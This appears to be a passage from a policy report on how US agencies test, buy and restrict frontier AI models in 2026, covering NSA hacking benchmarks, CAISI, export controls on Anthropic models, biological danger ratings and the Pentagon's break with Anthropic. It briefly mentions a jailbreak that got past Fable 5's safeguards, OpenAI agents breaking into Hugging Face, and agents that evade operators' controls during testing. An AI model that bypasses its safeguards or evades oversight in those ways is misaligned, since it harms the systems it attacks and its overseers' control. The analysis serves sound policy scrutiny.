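Cyber Command's own account also suggests that it chooses models for their performance. Its chief AI officer, Brig. Gen. Novotny, told Axios that the command wants to test and use the strongest models it can get, whoever makes them. He said it would train models for its missions and then "prove it out" by checking that they did what it expected. A buyer that tests models this way has little use for a developer's rating, except perhaps to decide which to test first. The command also had dedicated money for AI for the first time in 2026, so it might have started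 buying more models that year even without new danger findings.

The rating may have mattered more to other audiences. Around the time of the April briefings, House Homeland Security members saw a demonstration of AI models with their safeguards disabled, which included ways to use them for a school shooting or a bombing. Some members called for guardrails afterward. A practitioner who sees a similar ability may instead want access to it.

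Ratings still help the seller indirectly. Approved users gain more from the restricted version when the public model refuses more requests, so a company that sells both has some reason to set its danger threshold low or rate its models cautiously. But refusals also drive customers away. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its response. Forlini reports that the models refused and that Hugging Face turned to an open-source Chinese model.

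Cyber Command is preparing to switch suppliers in much the same way. Novotny said it was building systems that let operators change models regardless of vendor, and described himself as "zero percent concerned about politics". If those systems work, a developer that restricts its best cyber model will have leverage over the command only while that model is clearly better than the alternatives. In UK AISI's tests, the best open-weight models were only months behind.

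## The US government as tester, regulator and customer

Since 2024 the US government has tested frontier models before their public release, at first through a small civilian office. On June 2, 2026, President Trump gave the NSA the lead role in assessing the models' hacking abilities. By most accounts, the NSA was already using Mythos. Ten days later his administration put export controls on Anthropic's two newest models.

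### CAISI's tests

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they did not provide for public reporting of the tests or include every frontier developer.

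In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI on national security testing. NIST said in its announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. PYMNTS described all 40-plus evaluations as pre-release tests, but NIST's total seems to include tests of models already on the market.

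Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can learn what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. A model that doesn't refuse hacking requests is also close to what an agency that conducts cyberattacks would want to use, so a safety test can double as a demonstration even if nobody planned it. NIST listed "a clear understanding in government of AI capabilities" among the purposes of the agreements, though it did not mention purchases.

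CAISI has had little visible effect on developers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI had about $15 million for the year, while UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Neither developers nor other agencies are legally required to act on CAISI's results. CAISI may have reported some weaknesses privately, since Transformer describes its technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington.

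### The order of June 2, 2026

Trump had planned to sign an AI security order in May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Under the draft order, developers would have shown the government their models 90 days before release. The order he signed in June cut the period to 30 days. David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, said the change would let companies take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

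The order created a process for models with advanced hacking abilities. The table follows the Federal Register text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Step | Who decides | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified benchmark and set a threshold | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, after consulting White House and Commerce officials | No |
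| Label a model above the threshold a "covered frontier model" | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials | No |
| Give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners get the model | The developer | Yes |
| Choose the "trusted partners" that get early access | The developer and the government together | Yes |

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Keeping the tasks secret makes it less likely that a model saw the answers in training, the problem that led OpenAI to build a new exploit test for Astra. It also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tasks are realistic or the threshold is sensible. The order did not define the threshold. It covers only hacking, so a model that could help make a biological weapon would not get the label on that basis.

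The 30 days come before a model goes to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government could therefore have a model well before the public does. The administration has not published the conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property and use that apply to access. These conditions could stop the NSA from using a test copy in its operations.

Developers have no right to see their models' results, because agencies share assessments with them only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that companies could neither see nor contest the NSA's test. He wrote, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." A developer that learned the label but not the scores would know that the NSA considered its model dangerous, but not which ability it most needed to guard against.

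A label from the NSA would be a stronger selling point than a developer's own danger rating, because the judgment would come from a likely customer. The developer might not be allowed to advertise the label, but officials who could see the results would not need the developer to promote the model.

The order also tells CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Three days later Trump signed the memorandum telling national security agencies to give their staff the most advanced models. The NSA's list of the most dangerous models would also be a very good guide for an agency looking for the best one for hacking.

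### What the program has done since

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary AI testing framework. It did not release the document or its metrics, or say when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

On August 27, after the White House had finished the framework, Tim Kosiba said the NSA wants "access to all the models." Defense One noted that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a model inside a government system or testing one for security. Kosiba did not name any companies or say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model, so his remark did not show that the program was fully running.

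Kosiba also seems to have been talking about more than the program. Earlier that month the White House had told major developers that the tests would not cover open-weight models, and he was speaking about an effort to obtain and deploy AI faster. His agency seems to want "all the models" for its own work as well as to judge their danger.

The best public evidence that a company has used the program is a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said in early September that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and that the process was "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He spoke of working closely with "the safety institutes in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere", so CAISI may have done some or all of the testing. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part, so the public can't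 learn whether Astra got the label.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal bodies to obtain the framework and related records. A White House spokesperson had said that the government would not publish everything that was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated July 31. Its grounds for withholding the framework included the exemption for classified information, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog's account of the government's letter. That seems to conflict with the spokesperson's remark, unless only parts of the framework are classified.

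Other records in the lawsuit concern GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the government set up under the same order. It collects reports from industry partners, whose names the administration hasn't released, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*. The order directed the Treasury to form the clearinghouse, in consultation with the NSA and others, and made it responsible for coordinating the search for flaws and the fixes.

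### The NSA's conflict of interest

The NSA judges whether a model is dangerous and may also want to use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. This would be a weakness even if the NSA had no use for the models, and the agency's interest in hacking foreign networks makes it worse.

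Suppose a developer gives the NSA a new model for 30 days, and the testers use it to find a zero-day in a router that many foreign governments own. The agency would normally have to submit the flaw for a decision on whether to disclose it. But it would have a month to study the flaw and look for others before the developer's partners started searching the same software. If the NSA also has a say in the clearinghouse, it might learn which flaws others were about to fix. The conditions on use may forbid this, but outsiders would have to see the conditions to check.

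The conflict of interest probably distorts what the NSA discloses more than what it measures. An agency that plans to use a model needs to know how well it works, so it would gain nothing from an inflated score. A developer with a weak model therefore could not expect the NSA to exaggerate the model's danger for long. But the NSA would gain from a low threshold, which would bring in more models for early testing, and from telling developers little about weaknesses it hopes to use.

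The NSA is also well qualified for the job because it has people who break into well-defended networks. Its classified tests could measure stealth and success against live defenders, which public tests leave out. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model* reports that Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking and cyber defense. Himes also wanted the Commerce Department to play a part.

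The NSA could keep its testers apart from its operators, but its intelligence collection and defense missions already overlap. Even its cybersecurity directorate works on both, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*.

The Federation proposes that government-contracted research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. It argues that these centers have no stake in the outcome because developers do not fund them. But they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agencies that might use the models than of the companies selling them. The Federation would also leave the final decision to officials with security clearances.

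### Who should test, and whether to publish

In May 2026, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate AI models, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Nextgov/FCW. The June order largely settled the question for tests of hacking ability by giving Commerce, through the director of NIST, only a consulting role in building the NSA's benchmark.

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. At the White House's direction, CAISI had also taken down its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The article, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, said some officials were upset with Cairncross because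 they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together. The Journal's sources were anonymous, but AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* found in November that CAISI had still not resumed publishing.

Companies also took sides. OpenAI discussed with officials the importance of preserving CAISI's power and publicly called for it to get more resources. The company knew CAISI's staff and may have expected a civilian tester to cause less delay than security officials would. Sacks worried that overzealous testing would slow the industry, whoever did it.

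Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish where possible. He argued that published results help other researchers, and he praised CAISI's reports on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models for helping American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. His argument is more about competition than accountability, but it shows that secrecy has drawbacks even for people who want the NSA involved. Detailed accounts of break-ins need to stay secret, but there is less reason to withhold overall scores, which UK AISI has published for several models.

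CAISI has also lost much of its independence. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and by November NIST's director was also running the center. By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

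Critics fear that the White House will change or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that officials should explain decisions with such large public consequences "in the public eye". Defenders of the new arrangement think closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. They may be right, but a larger budget for secret work would do little for people who want the center's findings published.

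The civilian and intelligence testers have cooperated since the dispute. In October CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that evade their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Companies may also take over some of the checking. In December the White House said the firms in its voluntary safety accord, including OpenAI and Anthropic, would each hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies would choose their own auditors, so an auditor's report would be a weaker check on a developer's claims than a published government test.

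### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but had extra safeguards. When a request touched on hacking, biology or chemistry, the older Opus 4.8 answered it instead.

Three days later, Amazon told senior White House officials about a jailbreak that got past Fable's safeguards, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). The same day, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", as Harris and Cho report. The Stimson Center says Anthropic found the rule too complicated to apply customer by customer, so it shut off both models for everyone.

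The government's testers had little part in the decision. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on its abilities. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the controls had taken effect.

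Bessent and Wiles, who had met Anthropic's chief executive about Mythos in April, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic and reopen access. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models. Harris and Cho mention no conditions. Political pressure therefore seems to have done at least as much to end the controls as any new evidence about the jailbreak.

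The Stimson Center warned that officials could use such measures to punish a company they considered disobedient, since the controls followed Anthropic's public quarrel with the Pentagon over military use of Claude. The administration's removal of Burns, which some attributed to its dislike of Anthropic, makes this suspicion reasonable. But the administration had also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer, and OpenAI had no comparable quarrel. Hostility to Anthropic may explain why the controls were so broad, but it can't fully explain why the administration wanted a say over powerful new models.

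### When officials adopt a model, restrict it or do both

Officials had known since April that Mythos could find and exploit flaws, and many of them had tried to get it. Amazon's June report of a failed safeguard suggested that anyone with a Fable account might be able to use abilities that Anthropic had meant for a few approved users. The difference between the two cases fits a pattern in which agencies adopt a dangerous model when its developer can keep it from the people they fear, and restrict it when the developer seems unable to.

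Bessent's actions also fit this pattern. In the spring, he and Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve chair, met Wall Street executives and told them to take Mythos seriously and use it to find weaknesses in their own defenses, according to PYMNTS. He had pushed for security to count for more in model evaluations, and in June he worked to restore access to Anthropic's models. These positions are consistent if he wanted American banks and agencies, but not hostile users, to have the strongest models.

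The pattern explains the controls on Fable 5 better than those on Mythos 5, which only approved organizations could use. Officials may have treated the two as one product because both use the same underlying model, or may have worried about foreign nationals at the approved organizations.

The government can also restrict a model and adopt it soon afterward. After the delay, GPT-5.6 reached the public in July, and federal customers could use it through OpenAI's service for government in August. A single arrangement can also do both. According to TecnoAndroid, Protect Democracy's lawsuit claims that OpenAI privately agreed to limit its most advanced models to partners the government selected. If so, officials were deciding who could use a dangerous capability while their own agencies were among the likeliest users. The June order openly allows the same thing through its joint choice of trusted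 partners.

The export controls targeted foreigners but also cut off some NSA teams' access to Mythos 5. An agency that depends on a developer's permission can lose access to a model because of another department's decision. This gives agencies a reason to seek copies that run on their own networks and to keep several suppliers.

The June episode gives developers a reason not to exaggerate danger. Anthropic lost the use of its two newest models for 18 days. The cost is uncertain because customers could switch to older models, but it could easily have exceeded the maximum value of the company's Pentagon award, about a day and a half of its sales. However, another company's finding set off the controls, and a developer can't prevent such findings by keeping its own reports modest.

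The Stimson Center argues that restrictions provide only a short delay before open models catch up, and that the money would be better spent on fixing software and strengthening networks. The administration has proposed cutting CISA's 2027 budget by $700 million, although the June order told the agency to help rural hospitals and local utilities get these models.

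## Biological danger findings and the demand for biodefense

The classified benchmark that President Trump ordered in June 2026 covers hacking but not biological weapons. Yet biology was the first field in which Anthropic and OpenAI applied the stricter safeguards that come with an upper danger threshold. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer.

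The United States has promised never to make a biological weapon, so its agencies can openly want a model's skill in biology only for defense. They later responded differently to the hacking results, because a government can authorize its own spies to break into a foreign network.

### What the Biological Weapons Convention allows

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bars its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins without a protective or other peaceful purpose. Members also may not make weapons to deliver them or help anyone else get such weapons. The United States gave up its offensive program in 1969, and a 1989 federal law allows a life sentence for anyone who makes a biological weapon.

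The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program after joining it. A lack of public contracts therefore can't prove that no government is secretly using AI to develop biological weapons. But the convention does mean that a developer can't openly sell a US agency help with such weapons, the way it might sell help with hacking.

The ban depends mostly on purpose, so a laboratory may grow a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine. Governments may therefore detect outbreaks and attacks, develop medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs, and assess threats. Threat assessment comes closest to weapons work because it requires considering what an attacker could achieve.

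Several US agencies fund biodefense. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, in the health department, funds companies that develop vaccines and treatments, and the National Institutes of Health fund much of the early-stage research. In the Pentagon, the Chemical and Biological Defense Program develops detectors, protective gear and countermeasures for troops, while the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the research agency DARPA fund new technology. The Energy Department's national laboratories do some of the research and have so far been AI developers' most visible partners in biology.

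Much of what these bodies buy isn't AI, so a biological danger finding can increase spending on biodefense without bringing the developer any business. An official alarmed by a report that a chatbot could help a terrorist might reasonably spend more on vaccines, air sensors or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

### OpenAI's "High" rating and Anthropic's two levels

In June 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its upcoming models to reach the "High" capability level in biology. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI conceded that its assessments relied on assumptions that are hard to test, and that access to laboratories and sensitive materials was still a barrier.

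In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as its first "High" model in biology. *Risky Business*, by the nuclear and biological security nonprofit NTI, praised the company for taking this precaution "even without definitive evidence of risk".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 defines two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

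Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not cross CB-2, adding that this was "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July and, "with some uncertainty", about Mythos 5.1 in September.

The two levels would matter to an agency for different reasons. CB-1 concerns novices, and a biodefense laboratory already employs trained microbiologists, so from a CB-1 finding it learns that more people may become dangerous, but not whether the model would help its own staff. A result near CB-2 is closer to evidence of usefulness, because a laboratory may also be short of experts with rare skills.

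One of Anthropic's exercises shows this overlap. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, planned how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all the teams with one on scientific quality and feasibility. The teams finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

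Anthropic called this the strongest sign of CB-2 ability from any single test, but a biodefense manager could reasonably see it as an advertisement. Both readings need caution, because there were only six teams, all of them had the model, and the 72.5-day figure was an estimate. The teams also did not test their plans in a laboratory. In Anthropic's chemistry exercises, testers found that the model presented invented figures as confidently as sourced ones, so a laboratory would have to check its work.

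Newer tests come closer to measuring what a scientist would want from a model. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI built the test from 21 unpublished results that seven academics supplied, partly to explore whether a model could help researchers decide what to test.

Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's CB-2 judgment. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the judgment rested mostly on exercises with human experts, in which the models fell short on strategic judgment, original ideas and well-calibrated advice. Such exercises are slower and more expensive to repeat than a benchmark. An agency with its own biologists could run similar exercises, but would need a version of the model that didn't refuse.

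Anthropic had also changed the definition of its upper threshold by the time it released Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards can "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", so the model would probably have crossed the old threshold. Anthropic avoided a more alarming label by changing the wording, whereas a company trying to impress defense agencies with its model's danger would have had reason to keep it.

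### The randomized laboratory trial

Both companies' lower thresholds depend on whether a model can help a novice do real laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this with 153 novices, randomly giving some access to language models and leaving the others with ordinary internet resources. The researchers registered the study's design in advance and used independent judges. Most earlier laboratory studies were small pilots, some with ten or fewer people, or covered only a short period.

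On the main measure, 5.2 percent of the novices with language models succeeded, compared with 6.6 percent of those without them. If the groups were about the same size, that is roughly four people against five. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a modest effect in either direction, but it is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into capable laboratory workers.

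Novices did much better on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent across several benchmarks. On one benchmark of long virology tasks, novices with models did no better than those with only the internet. Together, the results suggest that a model's help with biology questions doesn't translate directly into success in the lab.

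The obvious explanation is that novices lack practical skill that is hard to put into words, but the models also made frequent errors. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organization RAND found these errors in transcripts from the laboratory trial, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Better models could correct that problem even if novices' manual skill stayed the same, so the trial is a weak guide to the models of late 2026.

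The trial suggests that OpenAI's "High" rating in 2025 was cautious. But if OpenAI had wanted to exaggerate the danger, it would have had little reason to stress that the rating was a precaution. And because the trial tested novices, it provides little evidence about Anthropic's concern that a well-funded team of experts could use Mythos 5 to develop a new weapon.

### Joint testing with the national laboratories

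OpenAI's biology work with the government began with testing. In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a study of whether GPT-4o could help people carry out standard laboratory tasks, with safe materials in place of dangerous ones. OpenAI wanted to learn how the model's vision and voice features affected the work. The laboratory assigned the project to a new group that assesses AI risks.

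Six months later, OpenAI said in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Scientists from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, two other national laboratories, would share it. OpenAI wrote that the partnership "builds on" its earlier work with Los Alamos assessing whether advanced models could help create biological weapons.

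This is the closest public link between a joint biological test and an agency's use of a model, but it is a loose one. OpenAI listed uses that included energy, disease treatment, physics and cybersecurity, and mentioned biological threats only as something the laboratories might learn to detect earlier. It gave no price and cited no test result as the reason for the agreement. The tests probably helped more by getting the two organizations used to working together than through their results.

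Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains US nuclear warheads, is a useful comparison. The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether people could use it to get dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The tests ran in a top-secret environment. Anthropic believed this was a first for a frontier model and a step toward similar partnerships with other agencies.

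The US government openly keeps nuclear weapons, unlike biological ones, so a treaty ban would not explain a lack of interest in using AI to help design them. Yet the public part of the NNSA's work with Anthropic has been about stopping leaks. Together they built a classifier that automatically separates harmless conversations about nuclear topics from worrying ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier was 96 percent accurate in preliminary testing and that Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through an industry group.

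This is probably because the NNSA already knows how to build nuclear weapons, so a model that repeated its secrets would be a problem for the agency. The NSA, however, can use a model that finds unknown flaws. This difference would remain even without the Biological Weapons Convention.

Testing may still have helped Anthropic reach agencies that handle secrets. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the company's partnership with the Department of Energy as an effort to find ways to deploy Claude safely in top-secret environments. A developer can get its model onto classified systems this way even if tests show that the model is harmless.

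### Biodefense programs and who pays for them

The table separates the tests from the arrangements under which government scientists could use a model for their own work.

| Date | Developer and partner | Arrangement | Money announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April 2024 | Anthropic and the NNSA | Testing for nuclear leaks, then a joint classifier | None |
| July 2024 | OpenAI and Los Alamos | Testing help with laboratory tasks | None |
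| January 2025 | OpenAI and three national laboratories | Use of a reasoning model on Venado | None |
| May 2026 | OpenAI and selected US and allied agencies | Use of GPT-Rosalind for public health and biodefense | None |
| July 2026 | OpenAI and Energy Department researchers | Free or discounted use of several products | $7 million in free use, plus discounts |

In its 2025 warning, which predicted a "High" rating, OpenAI also announced a biodefense summit for that July, partly to "deepen our partnerships with the U.S. and aligned governments", and promised vetted institutions access to its most helpful models. It described safety and security as "increasingly indispensable services and sectors that will pencil out for investors". OpenAI was open about expecting a market, although it was mostly describing opportunities for new companies.

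In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a specialized model for life-science research that only approved organizations can use. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, published in May, OpenAI offered the model to selected US and allied agencies with public health or biodefense missions. Lawrence Livermore was already examining how OpenAI's tools could help it develop medical countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a research center that does much of its work for the Pentagon, planned to use the model to screen enzymes for treatments and to study emerging biological threats.

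*OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had briefed the White House and several agencies on its approach. Officials heard about an ability and an offer of access at about the same time, as they had when OpenAI demonstrated its cyber model in April. Nobody has published what OpenAI told them about danger.

A month later, OpenAI came closer to using its evaluations as a selling point. *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) said the company knew from its own evaluations that advanced models could "meaningfully assist biology workflows". OpenAI expected such abilities to spread and wanted to build defenses with trusted partners before less responsible people could use those abilities for harm. The plan asked governments to fund testing and modernize how they buy technology. It clearly appealed to demand for defense, but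 it cited no test score and did not ask for any particular purchase.

The plan's approved uses do not include dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. The Biological Weapons Convention does not plainly forbid every such experiment if the purpose is protective, so OpenAI's terms are stricter than the treaty. An agency that wanted to use a model for this kind of research to assess threats would need another supplier or a separate agreement.

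Most of the funding in these programs goes from the developers to the scientists. In *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), OpenAI promised $4 million in free use of its coding tool for about 2,000 researchers and $3 million for two large projects. It also offered researchers up to $10 million worth of use for $2.5 million. The two projects concern superconductors and the limits of what AI can discover without new experiments, not biodefense. A smaller part of the offer was GPT-Rosalind, for selected national-laboratory researchers with eligible biology projects.

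Britain has a similar arrangement. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the country's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million in public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to help develop medicines and vaccines, and will try to stop people from using it to make biological weapons. If the companies' commitments resemble OpenAI's offer to American scientists, much of the £200 million could be free use of models.

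Drug companies are more obvious paying customers for biology models than defense and intelligence agencies are. GPT-Rosalind's early users included Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI reported better scores in medicinal chemistry and genomic analysis when it released GPT-Rosalind-6 in October 2026. A drug company would value those improvements whether or not the model was dangerous.

GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as the general model GPT-6 Astra but differs in what it refuses. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, it refused 9.4 percent of questions and Astra refused 29.2 percent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). It still refuses to help make biological weapons. Agencies apply for access through a separate route, which covers only approved uses in biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefense.

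Real misuse may interest agencies in biodefense more than a test does. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. An intelligence agency would want to know who those scientists were and what they were trying to do, but it could get that information from Anthropic without buying a model.

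### Whether any purchase followed a finding

None of the arrangements in the table has a published contract that cites a biological danger finding. Buntz mentions OpenAI's $200 million Pentagon award alongside its biodefense program, but that award covered general warfighting and administrative work. A contract citing such a finding might exist but not be public. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, recounts that The Intercept had to sue to get records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

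Public evidence suggests that concern about biological risk gave developers a reason to work with national laboratories and later to offer them models. It doesn't show that any agency paid for a model because of a finding about biological danger. Agency sales have produced little publicly visible revenue, so they look like a poor reason for a developer to overstate that danger.

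## Why the Pentagon dropped Anthropic despite its models' capabilities

Anthropic published the most publicized danger finding of 2026 but lost the largest defense buyer. This is the hardest case for the claim that danger findings make agencies want a model. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic more than five weeks before the company announced Mythos Preview, so the finding came too late to prevent the break. It could still have brought the Pentagon back, but had not by late November.

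### The demand for "all lawful purposes"

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, reviewed the company's relationship with the Pentagon in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects, and government customers had praised Claude's performance.

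By January 2026 Anthropic's terms of use for Pentagon customers were looser than its public ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had therefore agreed to military hacking before Mythos Preview made its models famous for it, and its dispute with the Pentagon was not about hacking.

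In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its limits and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. By May, MeriTalk reported, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael claimed that the whole industry had accepted the department's position "except for one".

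### Anthropic's two exceptions and the Pentagon's objection

In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said Anthropic accepted 98 or 99 percent of what the Pentagon wanted to do. He worried that the government could buy data from private firms and have AI analyze all of it. He said this was legal because the law predated AI that could make such data useful.

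Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons covered only those that fire without any human involvement, not the partly autonomous ones used in Ukraine. He thought that current models were too unpredictable to control fully autonomous weapons and that nobody had settled who would oversee an army of drones with no soldiers making the decisions. He conceded that democracies might someday need such weapons.

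The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. A senior official told CNN that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use of a critical capability (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic says the Pentagon's supply chain risk label*). Michael claimed in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander could reasonably find that unacceptable during an operation.

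Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the two limits. The company had no technical way to enforce them, because it can't see the Pentagon's prompts or change or shut off a model already in use. But a contract limit still has some force, since a supplier could sue over a violation or decline to provide the next model.

CBS's interviewer told Amodei that the Pentagon claimed to have agreed in principle to both restrictions. If so, the two sides mostly disagreed about whether a company could put such limits in a contract or had to rely on the law and the department's own policies.

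### The designations of early 2026

On February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that their concerns were understandable. He said other vendors had never raised them and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without Anthropic's restrictions.

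Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

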